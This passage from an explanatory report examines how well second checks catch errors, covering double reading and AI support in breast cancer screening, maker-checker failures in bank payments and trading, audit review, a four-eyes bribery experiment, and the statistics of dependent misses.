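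The Dutch figures also permit a rough estimate of added detection. The programme found 704 cancers, including six that came to light only because a radiographer had raised a concern, and another 162 surfaced before the next round. Of these 866 cancers, the first reader missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of them:

82 ÷ 250 = 0.33

That is almost the same share as in the 2026 trial of nurses, but this may be a coincidence, because the 250 include tumours that nobody could have seen. For England, the British rate of 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women implies an added detection of about 21%.

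Neither study compared double reading with reading by radiologists who knew they had no second reader. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently in that situation. If the first readers would have been more careful alone, these figures overstate what the second reader adds.

The extra cancers may also matter less than the average one. In England, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader found were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm. Finding a dangerous tumour early is valuable, but some small tumours would never have caused harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Coolen and colleagues also discuss Spanish studies by Posso and colleagues, who found no significant increase in cancers detected with double reading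 and concluded that it was not cost-effective. Those studies were smaller and their programme used arbitration, which may explain part of the difference.

### Seeing the first reader's verdict

English screening software can hide the first reader's decision and show the second reader only the word "Entered". Only some centres use this option. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used this difference between centres to test whether second readers copy first readers. They analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For 34% of the women, the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision.

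When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded to that decision and in 33.0% if not. After adjustment for differences between readers, centres and women, blinded second readers agreed with 69.8% of recalls for women attending their first screening, and unblinded ones agreed with 74.7%. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second reader recalled 2.3% of the women, whether blinded or not. Unblinded second readers thus seem to have copied some decisions to recall but not decisions against recall, perhaps because they expect to clear nearly every woman anyway.

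A second reader who copies the first reader's false alarm does harm because two votes for recall usually bypass arbitration. When second readers could not see the first reader's decision, centres recalled 3.96% of women after arbitration, compared with 4.16% when they could. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without it. Sensitivity was practically the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

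The centres chose whether to blind their second readers, so other differences between centres may have affected recalls. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though first readers have no earlier verdict to copy. Those whose colleague would see their decision may have been more cautious about missing something, or the centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff. The evidence of copying is stronger than the evidence that blinding reduced recalls, because blinded and unblinded second readers behaved differently only when the first reader had recommended recall.

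In the Netherlands, blinding had a larger effect. In a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, as described by Cooper and colleagues, sensitivity was 83.1% with blinded second readers and 75.5% with unblinded ones. Blinding also led to fewer interval cancers (1.5 per 1,000 screenings, compared with 2.1) but more false alarms. The Dutch programme recalled women without arbitration, so every cancer that a blinded second reader spotted led to tests. When third readers later arbitrated the disagreements for the study, the gap narrowed, with estimated sensitivities of 76% with blinding and 72.7% without. Arbitration therefore probably explains some of the difference from England, since arbitrators dismiss some of the cancers that blinding helps second readers to report.

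Older European guidelines recommended blinding second readers, but the version that Cooper and colleagues cite makes no recommendation for routine screening. Cooper and colleagues favour blinding wherever a programme arbitrates disagreements. Their evidence that this reduces false alarms is only moderate, but blinding takes little effort when the software already includes the option, and neither country's results suggest that it makes readers miss more cancers.

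### Does a different reading order help?

A second reader is less useful if both readers lose concentration at the same point in a batch of mammograms. Psychologists have often observed that people detect fewer targets the longer they monitor a screen, an effect called the vigilance decrement. In England, the two readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both will be less attentive when they read the last mammograms.

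Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a randomised trial at 46 English centres to test whether it helps if the two readers go through a batch in opposite orders. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and recalls and disagreements hardly differed either. The researchers also found no effect at the 16 centres that blinded the second reader.

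The remedy failed because there was no decline in detection to correct. Readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). Over the same 40 women, the share that a single reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers raised fewer false alarms without finding fewer cancers.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from staggering two checkers where attention fades. A batch takes at most half an hour, while the decline in vigilance usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to reach its full extent, and experienced specialists may be less prone to it than the volunteers in laboratory experiments. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that only four of 608 studies on the subject took place in real work. One of those four, a study of radar operators, also found no decline.

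### When AI takes over part of the second reading

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist with AI support could replace two for most women. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

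For examinations with scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. A radiologist looked at every examination, and people made every decision to recall.

| | AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
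| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues report that screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%) and needed 44% fewer readings. False alarms were almost equal. In the first 80,000 women, the gain had been 20%. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work better with the AI, but the increase could also be due to chance.

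*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, which was 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval falls just inside that limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the result because the data are also compatible with an 18% rise in interval cancers.

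The higher sensitivity is also easy to overinterpret, because most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer cancers surfacing later. AI support led to 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Many of the additional cancers may be tumours that would otherwise have been found at the next round, and some may never have caused harm. Telling them apart would take longer follow-up.

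The MASAI researchers randomised women to two complete procedures, which differed in the risk scores, the marks and the number of readers. No group had one reader without AI, or two readers with AI for everyone, so we can't tell from this trial how much the AI helped or how much was lost by removing the second reader. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading and may have worked differently because of it.

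Hernström and colleagues deliberately used the risk score to prime readers to look harder at examinations where cancer was likely and to be slower to raise an alarm where it wasn't. Readers did not simply obey the AI. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial had no group with the score hidden, so it is unknown whether readers would have done even better without it.

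The findings are hard to apply to other kinds of second check. The radiologists were mostly experienced, they had a single well-defined question to answer, and later tests on recalled women showed them whether their suspicions were right. In MASAI, the AI sorted images that people then read in full. No one checked the AI's own work, as a person does when approving a payment or command that an AI agent has prepared. The findings are limited even for mammography, because the trial covered one country with few recalls, one make of X-ray machine and one AI product.

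Other studies of AI in screening mostly had similar results. Gilbert and colleagues (2008) had the mammograms of 28,204 women read both by two people and by one person using older detection software. According to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, the two methods found nearly the same number of cancers (7.06 and 7.02 per 1,000), but the software led to more recalls (3.9% against 3.4%). The newer Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing AI as a direct replacement for the second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with an interval from no difference to 9% more. Two radiologists still decided together, in consensus meetings, on the cases the AI had flagged.

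England began recruiting for a much larger trial in late 2026. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) names it as EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its size at nearly 700,000 women over three years. At the rates seen in the Swedish MASAI trial, which had 175 interval cancers, that many women would have more than 1,000. If the English researchers count them, they will be much more likely to find out whether AI support makes such cancers less common.

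## Dual control in finance: payment errors, audit review and fraud

Breast screening programmes can estimate how many cancers two readers miss, but banks publish no comparable estimates for payment errors. The payment errors that reach the courts and newspapers are ones that checks failed to stop, so these cases show how checks fail but not how often. The measured detection rates in finance come from auditing experiments with deliberately planted errors.

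Under dual control, the employee who enters a payment is the maker and the second employee is the checker. For some payments a bank adds an approver, usually someone more senior, who gives final permission. Dual control is one form of separation of duties, the principle that no single person should be able to start a transaction, approve it and record it in the accounts. An employee with all three powers could pay himself and hide the payment.

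### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August, the bank intended to send them $7.8 million in interest. According to a case summary by Midpage (2022), a legal research service, Citibank also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal, which was not due until 2023.

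The federal trial court in Manhattan explained in its February 2021 findings how this payment got past a maker, a checker and an approver. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay only the interest, so staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, they had to enter an internal account in three separate fields. The maker filled in only the field labelled "principal", and the checker and the approver also believed that this was enough.

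Emails among the three described the principal as going to the internal account, so each knew what to expect before looking at the screen. The procedure was therefore a primed double-check, but an independent one would probably have failed too. If all three had entered the payment separately, each would have filled in the same single field, and their entries would have matched.

Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank but didn't show the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning gave them no reason to stop. Seeing the amount, about $900 million, might have stopped them, because it was more than a hundred times what they meant to pay.

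The same checker found the error the next morning through reconciliation, which compares what the bank meant to pay with what its accounts show. He had presumably learned nothing new about the three fields overnight, but he could now see where the money had gone, and this contradicted his belief in a way the entry screen had not.

By then the lenders had the money. Citibank recovered about $385 million, but ten loan managers refused to return roughly $500 million, and the trial court allowed them to keep it. An appeal court set that decision aside in September 2022 because the debt was not yet due and the lenders had good reason to suspect a mistake. They had reason to suspect one because Revlon was insolvent, its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and nobody had sent the required notice of early repayment.

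The lenders did their own check, comparing the payment with what Revlon owed them. The amounts matched, so they concluded that the payment was intentional. In the terms Pfeiffer and colleagues use for hospitals, the comparison succeeded, but the lenders did not act on a plausibility review, which would have meant asking why an insolvent company was repaying a loan three years early. The appeal court held that they should at least have called Citibank.

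### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, traces the error to a backup screen that the bank rarely used. In mid-March, a sanctions screening system had blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff then told a payments employee to enter them by hand on the backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete the zeros but did not.

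A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error and let it through for processing at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with Citigroup's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

In the insulin case described earlier, the checker could not have seen which drug was in the syringe. Here, the wrong amount was presumably on the screen, and even a checker who knew nothing about the client could have seen that it was impossible. But the checker may have been as unfamiliar with the backup screen as the maker was, and then neither would have known to look for the extra zeros.

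Citigroup regards the episode as a success for its other controls. Estrada (2025), in *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, quotes a spokesperson who said that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. This is plausible for $81 trillion, which no bank has, but less reassuring about smaller errors, since Citibank's controls did not stop a mistaken payment of $894 million in 2020.

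### The London trading error of May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business relied on automatic limits, on warnings to the trader and on staff who monitored orders after they were sent. None of these controls required a second person to approve a trade beforehand. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority together fined the business about £61.6 million over an error on 2 May 2022.

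The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the value before continuing, but looked at only one box on the screen. That box normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed had failed, the software used a price of −1, and the box displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen displayed the correct total.

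A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which stopped an order outright. The trader could dismiss the other 646 with one click, without reading them, and did so. The warning about the basket's total value stated only that the software could not calculate the total without market data.

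After the hard blocks had removed part of the basket, a final confirmation window displayed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times larger than intended. The trader clicked "OK", even though this window, unlike the warning in the Revlon case, showed the amount. Displaying the right number is evidently not enough when somebody has just clicked through hundreds of warnings and believes the figure is already confirmed.

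Automatic controls did much better than people. They blocked, rejected or suspended orders worth $418 billion, about 94% of the basket, although some of the suspended orders had already been partly carried out. This result comes from a single error. By the time the trader cancelled the basket, 14 minutes after placing it, the business had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on a basket's total value would have prevented the incident. The equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013.

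The staff who monitored orders had several chances to step in. The usual team was on leave, and a desk that mainly served outside clients was covering for it. This desk received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and escalated none. While prices fell, its staff called other desks and read the newswires to find out what was moving the market. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

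The trader discovered the error on a screen showing the desk's overall risk. The position should have been about $1.1 billion in one direction, but it was $800 million in the other and growing fast.

An earlier incident shows that a second person can also make an error worse. In May 2018, a client asked the London business to move a large holding of shares, which required it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring desk noticed the rejected sale too late, but it split the purchase in two and resubmitted the first part in time for the close. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up, and the business lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. According to the PRA, the trader had not told the monitoring desk that the two orders belonged together, and the desk's software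 did not link them.

| | Revlon, 2020 | London trade, 2022 | Client credit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $7.8 million | $58 million | $280 |
| Amount entered in error | About $894 million in principal | $444 billion | $81 trillion |
| People who let it through | Three | One, after 711 warnings | Two |
| How somebody found it | Reconciliation | Overall risk position | Account balances |
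| Time until found | Next morning | 11 minutes | 90 minutes after posting |
| Result | About $500 million in dispute until the 2022 appeal | $48 million loss | No money lost |

In each of the three cases, somebody found the error by looking at its effect on an account or a position, after one or more people had looked at the entry itself and missed it. These cases do not show that reconciliation generally catches more errors than a second check. An error of hundreds of millions of dollars stands out in a balance, but an error of a few hundred dollars may not. And if a checker had stopped any of these transactions, nobody outside the bank would have heard of it.

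### Why there is no detection rate for payments

The closest available statistic on payment errors is an internal Citigroup count. According to the Irish Times, the bank had 10 "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, meaning that it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers said that near misses of this size were unusual in American banking. But banks don't have to report them to regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures to compare with Citigroup's.

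These counts also do not give a detection rate, because they leave out the wrong payments that checkers stopped. With such small numbers, the fall from 13 to 10 may be due to chance.

Some percentages that banks use internally can be mistaken for detection rates. The PRA reports that in 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business that later made the London trade. They found four badly designed and rated "overall control effectiveness" at 79%. Since 15 is 79% of 19, the rating seems to be the share of controls in which the auditors found no fault. It doesn't measure how many errors those controls would stop. Testing existing controls can also easily overlook a missing one, such as the limit on a basket's total value.

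### How many errors audit reviewers find

When an accounting firm audits a company, its staff record their tests and conclusions in working papers. A more senior auditor reviews these papers, and often a manager reviews them again, before the firm gives its opinion on the accounts. This second check takes up more than half of an audit manager's working hours, according to Bamber and Ramsay (2001) in *Research Summary 13*.

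Researchers can easily test audit review by planting errors in working papers, which is harder to do with bank payments. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises earlier experiments in which reviewers rarely found more than 50% of the errors, even in highly simplified tasks, and found fewer than half in somewhat more realistic ones. By comparison, nurses working alone in the 2026 trial caught 66% of errors, and pharmacists who compared finished medicines with orders caught about 95%.

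The low rates probably have more to do with the kind of error than with careless reviewers. Researchers distinguish mechanical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a miscopied number, from conceptual errors, in which an auditor applies the wrong test or misreads its result. For example, an auditor might find several unrecorded bills in a small sample and fail to examine more. Everything on the page could then be correct, so the reviewer would have to notice that work is missing. Much of a pharmacist's check consists of comparing two documents, which can't reveal this kind of error.

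Reviewers of different rank tend to find different kinds of errors. In an experiment reported in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002), seniors detected more of the mechanical errors and managers more of the conceptual ones. Gold and colleagues cite a study in which junior staff were better than seniors at finding mechanical errors and worse at finding conceptual ones. A more senior checker is therefore not necessarily better at finding every kind of error. Staff who do calculations every day may be more likely to notice a wrong sum than a manager who no longer does them.

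These differences make a second reviewer more useful. Two reviewers who each find half of the errors could together find anywhere from half to all of them, depending on how much their findings overlap. Owhoso and colleagues found that a senior and a manager who both specialised in the client's industry each caught errors that the other had missed.

Owhoso and colleagues also compared real teams of a senior and a manager with nominal teams, which they formed by combining the results of seniors and managers who had worked individually. A nominal team gets credit for every error that either member found. The real teams found fewer mechanical errors than the nominal teams, but about as many conceptual ones. One possible reason is that managers don't recheck the sums when they know a senior has already reviewed the file.

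Industry knowledge also mattered. Gold and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, specialists found 75% of the errors that were common in their industry, well above the usual ceiling. Auditors were not effective at finding errors outside their specialisation, and real teams did worse than nominal teams on both kinds of error. A bank or hospital that assigns second checks to whichever colleague is free may therefore catch far fewer errors than it would if the same checks were done by someone who knows the work.

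Audit reviewers who looked for only one kind of error took longer on average and made more mistakes than those who looked for every kind, according to Bamber and Ramsay's *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*. In their experiment, 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed a realistic set of working papers. Half looked for one kind of error and half looked for everything. The professional literature of the time had advised firms to specialise reviews, which would make sense if seniors are better at finding mechanical errors and managers at finding conceptual ones. Gold and colleagues also count these experiments as evidence that unrestricted reviews detect more errors.

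Part of the explanation may be that each error has two chances of being found when both reviewers look for everything, but only one when they divide the errors between them. The specialised reviewers were also slower, perhaps because they still had to read the whole file to understand any part of it, and then spent extra time deciding which problems were theirs to report.

How a reviewer regards the person who prepared the work may also affect how many errors the reviewer finds. In an experiment described in *Coaching Today's Auditors*, 132 audit seniors reviewed a colleague's search for unrecorded debts, in which the researchers had planted errors. The seniors read that the colleague worked either in their own office or abroad, and that he was either likely or unlikely to work on the same audit the next year. They gave more instructive comments to colleagues from their own office and to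 those likely to return. Seniors who gave more instructive comments also found more of the errors. The abstract of the published version, included in a list of new research from NC State University (2024), reports the same association.

This result is evidence against the worry that reviewers who spend time teaching a colleague must find fewer mistakes. It does not show that coaching makes people better checkers, because reviewers who coached more also took more time, and a careful person may both write better comments and find more errors.

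Auditors prepare better papers when they know somebody will read them, a benefit of review that a reviewer's detection rate doesn't measure. Gold and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect. The 2026 trial found the opposite among early-career nurses, who put in less effort when they checked first in a pair. The difference may arise because supervisors judge auditors by their papers, whereas the nurses worked with a partner.

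Gold and colleagues' own experiment concerned errors that an auditor finds after the review, while rereading a file for some other reason. Reporting such an error is awkward because it also exposes the supervisor who missed it. More than 190 auditors in Germany considered a case in which they had found an error that probably affected the client's accounts. They were more willing to report it if their office treated mistakes as something to learn from than if it looked for someone to blame. In offices that looked for someone to blame, they were also less willing to report a colleague's error than their own.

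Both effects appeared only for mechanical errors, and the experiment measured what auditors said they would do rather than what they did. Even so, it suggests that auditors notice some errors but don't report them, a failure that seeded-error studies can miss.

### Does a second official reduce bribery?

An honest checker who notices a mistake has no reason to let it through, but a checker who notices fraud may want a share of the proceeds. Anti-corruption bodies nevertheless recommend the four-eyes principle, reasoning that a briber must then win over two officials instead of one.

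*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this reasoning with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In the basic game, a briber and an official play ten rounds. The briber starts each round with 12 units of money and may send some to the official, and the experimenter triples whatever he sends. If the official accepts the bribe, she then decides whether to do the briber a favour, which costs her 4 units, earns him 16 and takes 24 from the public. Other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders stood in for the public, and the losses were real money.

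Suppose the briber sends 5 units. If the official accepts them and does the favour, both finish the round with 23 units:

Briber: 12 − 5 + 16 = 23

Official: 12 + (3 × 5) − 4 = 23

If the official keeps the bribe and does nothing, she finishes with 27 and the briber with 7. A selfish official would therefore never do the favour in a single round. Over ten rounds she has a reason to, because a briber who gets nothing for his money will probably stop paying.

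In the four-eyes version, two officials decide together. Each first chooses separately. If they disagree, they see each other's choice and choose again, and if they still disagree, they can exchange messages for one minute. If they then fail to agree, the honest choice takes effect, so either official can veto the favour. If the two decided independently, this veto could only reduce corruption. For example, if each would do the favour 25% of the time, both would agree to it only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25).

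| Who decides | What each official receives | Average bribe sent | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one briber | Full tripled bribe | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official, two bribers in the group | Full tripled bribe | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials together | Full tripled bribe | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials together | Half the tripled bribe | 4.15 | 42% |

Pairs of officials were much more corrupt than single ones, and they often made corrupt deals that one of them had initially opposed and could have blocked. When each official received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed about the favour in 51 of 160 cases, and 37 of those still ended in a corrupt deal. When they had to split the bribe, they disagreed in 93 of 240 cases, and 49 of those ended in a corrupt deal.

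Almost all of the increase came after the first choice. Both officials favoured the corrupt deal from the start in 24% of cases with the full bribe and 22% with the split one. If the game had ended there, with the veto in force, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials. Both rates are far above the 6% expected if the two officials had chosen independently, probably because both had seen the same bribe and been through the same earlier rounds.

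The messages suggest how the honest officials changed their minds. Only 12% of the 132 statements mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for a way to earn more from the briber. Pairs also bargained harder, which seems to have taught the briber that small bribes would get him nothing. Schikora's statistical model estimates that pairs completed the deal 70% to 72% of the time for a bribe of 8 units, compared with 52% to 56% for single officials. For a bribe of 3 units, pairs were slightly less likely than single officials to complete it.

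The experiment seriously challenges the idea that two officials must be more honest than one, but it only partly resembles a bank. The rules gave both officials a share of the bribe from the start, whereas a dishonest maker has to find out whether a checker will join him, and risks exposure by asking. Participants could not report a partner or lose a job, and the instructions never mentioned corruption. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 28 pairs. The results apply best to situations in which both people already stand to gain and can talk privately before they decide.

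A later experiment, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), found that the four-eyes principle reduced bribes in repeated play. Schikora's participants also played repeatedly, so repetition alone can't explain why the two experiments disagree. Together they don't establish whether a second person generally reduces bribery, and the effect probably depends on details such as who shares the gains and whether the two people can confer.

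Evidence from real frauds has the same gap as evidence from payment errors. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly collects cases that its members have investigated. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 frauds in its 2024 report, about three times as many as the next most common method. In its recent reports, roughly half of the cases involved two or more people acting together.

That share doesn't measure how often dual control fails, because the reports contain only frauds that somebody discovered. If dual control deters most employees who would steal alone, a larger proportion of the remaining frauds will involve collusion, even if the total falls. Collusion may also be easier to discover than a lone theft, since each accomplice might talk. A checker who is taking part in the fraud will approve the payment however well the bank has designed the check, so exposing the fraud depends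 on information from outside the pair, such as a colleague's tip or someone else's review of the accounts.

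## When two checks are independent

Even honest people who work in separate rooms and never speak can miss the same errors. The more often this happens, the less a second checker adds.

"Independent" has two meanings here. Two checks are procedurally independent if neither person sees the other's answer before giving their own. They are statistically independent if one person missing an error doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. A hospital can require procedural independence, for example by having two nurses calculate a dose separately, but it can't require statistical independence, which depends on the errors, the people and their working conditions.

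Many hospital staff don't value procedural independence. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential to a double-check, while three quarters preferred to do the check together. But even if two nurses follow the procedure perfectly, both may misread the same badly printed label.

### The chance that both checkers miss an error

Suppose that two checkers each miss 37% of errors. If their misses are statistically independent, the chance that both miss an error is the product of the two rates:

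0.37 × 0.37 = 0.137

If each checker independently misses 37% of errors, two checkers would together catch about 86%. The chance that three checkers all miss an error is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%.

Multiplying the average rates in this way doesn't account for some errors being harder to see than others. Suppose there are equal numbers of easy errors, which each checker misses 10% of the time, and hard errors, which each misses 64% of the time. The average miss rate is still 37%. Suppose also that the checkers never influence each other, so that multiplying is correct for any particular error. Both then miss an easy error 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and a hard one 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). On average, both miss 21% of errors, so the pair catches only 79%.

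| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the first checker misses | 5 | 32 | 37 |
| Errors both checkers miss | 0.5 | 20.5 | 21 |

The second checker is as good as the first and would catch 63 of the original 100 errors. But 32 of the 37 errors the first checker missed are hard, so the second catches only 16 of the 37, or 43%. A third checker would catch an even smaller share, about 37% of the remaining 21.

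The same thing happens with any mixture of easy and hard errors. If *q* is the miss rate for a particular error and *m* is the average of *q* over all errors, the chance that both checkers miss is the average of *q*². The variance of *q*, which measures how much the errors differ in difficulty, is the average of (*q* − *m*)². Multiplying this out gives the average of *q*² minus *m*², so:

Chance that both miss = *m*² + variance of *q*

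A variance can't be negative, so two equally good checkers never do better than the simple product implies, and they do worse whenever errors differ in difficulty. In the example, both miss rates are 0.27 away from the average, so the variance is 0.27², or 0.073. Adding that to the simple product, 0.137, gives a 0.21 chance that both checkers miss an error.

Because the formula squares these distances, small differences in difficulty have little effect. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives detection rates of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones. In a text with equal numbers of both, two readers would catch 92.4% of the errors, compared with the 93.0% predicted by multiplying their average miss rates.

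### Groups of three checking a spreadsheet

For *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked 60 undergraduates to look for eight seeded errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then again in 20 groups of three. The students caught 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. If their misses had been statistically independent, groups of three would have caught 95% (1 − 0.37³).

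The meetings can't explain much of the gap. No group found a new error when it met, and only one group lost an error that a member had found earlier. That is one of 160 chances to catch an error (20 groups with eight errors each), or 0.6 percentage points. The other 11 or so points come from students in the same group missing the same errors.

Differences in difficulty could explain this even if the students did not influence each other. If individuals missed half of the errors 4% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, they would catch 63% alone and 83% in groups of three, as in the experiment. Other pairs of rates would also fit, but research on other spreadsheets has found differences of similar size. Panko's 2016 review describes a study by Anderson in which experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them caught the three hardest errors, and fewer than 40%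 caught half of the errors. More than 40% missed even the simplest errors.

Panko (2006), in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing*, adds that groups outperformed individuals mainly on the errors that individuals found hardest to detect. Hard errors can still be the ones that groups miss most often. In the worked example, three checkers raise the detection rate from 90% to 99.9% for easy errors and from 36% to 74% for hard ones. The gain is larger for hard errors because there is more room for improvement, but nearly every error that all three checkers miss is still a hard one.

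Individuals also found more errors when they had to keep looking. Panko made the students in the main experiment spend 45 minutes on the spreadsheet. He let another group stop when they thought they had done all they could. That group spent 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors.

Software inspection shows a similar pattern with a much lower detection rate. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals caught 23% of seeded errors and teams of three caught 44%. If the individuals' misses had been independent, teams would have caught 54%. Panko recommends team inspection because individuals miss so much. His own experiment supports having several inspectors but gives little reason for them to meet, since combining their three lists would have kept every error they found.

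### Why pairs of nurses caught fewer errors than predicted

In the 2026 nurse trial, single checks caught 66.3% of the planted errors and pairs caught 77.7%. Although the pairs' checks were procedurally independent, they caught well below the 88.6% expected from two statistically independent checks. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true rate for a single check were 60.9%, the bottom of its confidence interval, two statistically independent checks would catch 84.7%, which is still above 81.9%, the top of the interval for pairs.

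The nurses may have missed the same errors because some were much harder to see than others. This would explain the whole gap only if the differences were large, for example if half of the errors were almost always caught and the other half were missed two thirds of the time. Differences that large are possible, since nurses checking alone in Douglass's simulation caught far more of the wrong vials than of the wrong doses.

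Another possible explanation is social loafing. The 10% drop that Westbrook reported would lower one checker's detection rate from 66% to about 60%. If both partners checked at that lower rate and their misses were independent, they would catch 84% of errors. A drop of this size would explain a little less than half of the gap. Social loafing would explain the whole gap only if each nurse's detection rate fell to about 53%.

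A pair may also fail to act on an error that one member has noticed, as some pairs did in Douglass's simulation. An experimenter who records only the pair's final decision would count this as a miss by both.

The results by experience level suggest that reduced effort or poor communication played a part. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone, so two independent checks would catch 86.5%. With double-checks they caught 82.5% (confidence interval 77.0% to 86.8%), which is compatible with statistical independence. Early-career nurses caught 73.0% alone, so two independent checks would catch 92.7%, but with double-checks they caught only 67.0%.

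Dependence alone can't make a pair catch fewer errors than one person. Even if the second nurse missed exactly the same errors as the first, an early-career pair would still catch 73.0%, the same as one early-career nurse. Unless the pairs' lower rate is due to chance, these nurses either checked less well in pairs or failed to act on what they found. The researchers assigned the sets of drugs at random, so harder errors probably don't explain the difference between the two groups of nurses.

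### Slips and shared causes

ISMP distinguishes endogenous errors, which are random slips that arise within one person, such as miscalculating a dose, from exogenous errors, which result from outside conditions such as a confusing label, a complicated task or an unclear display. A colleague will rarely make the same slip but can easily be misled by the same label, so ISMP expects independent double-checks to catch endogenous errors more often than exogenous ones.

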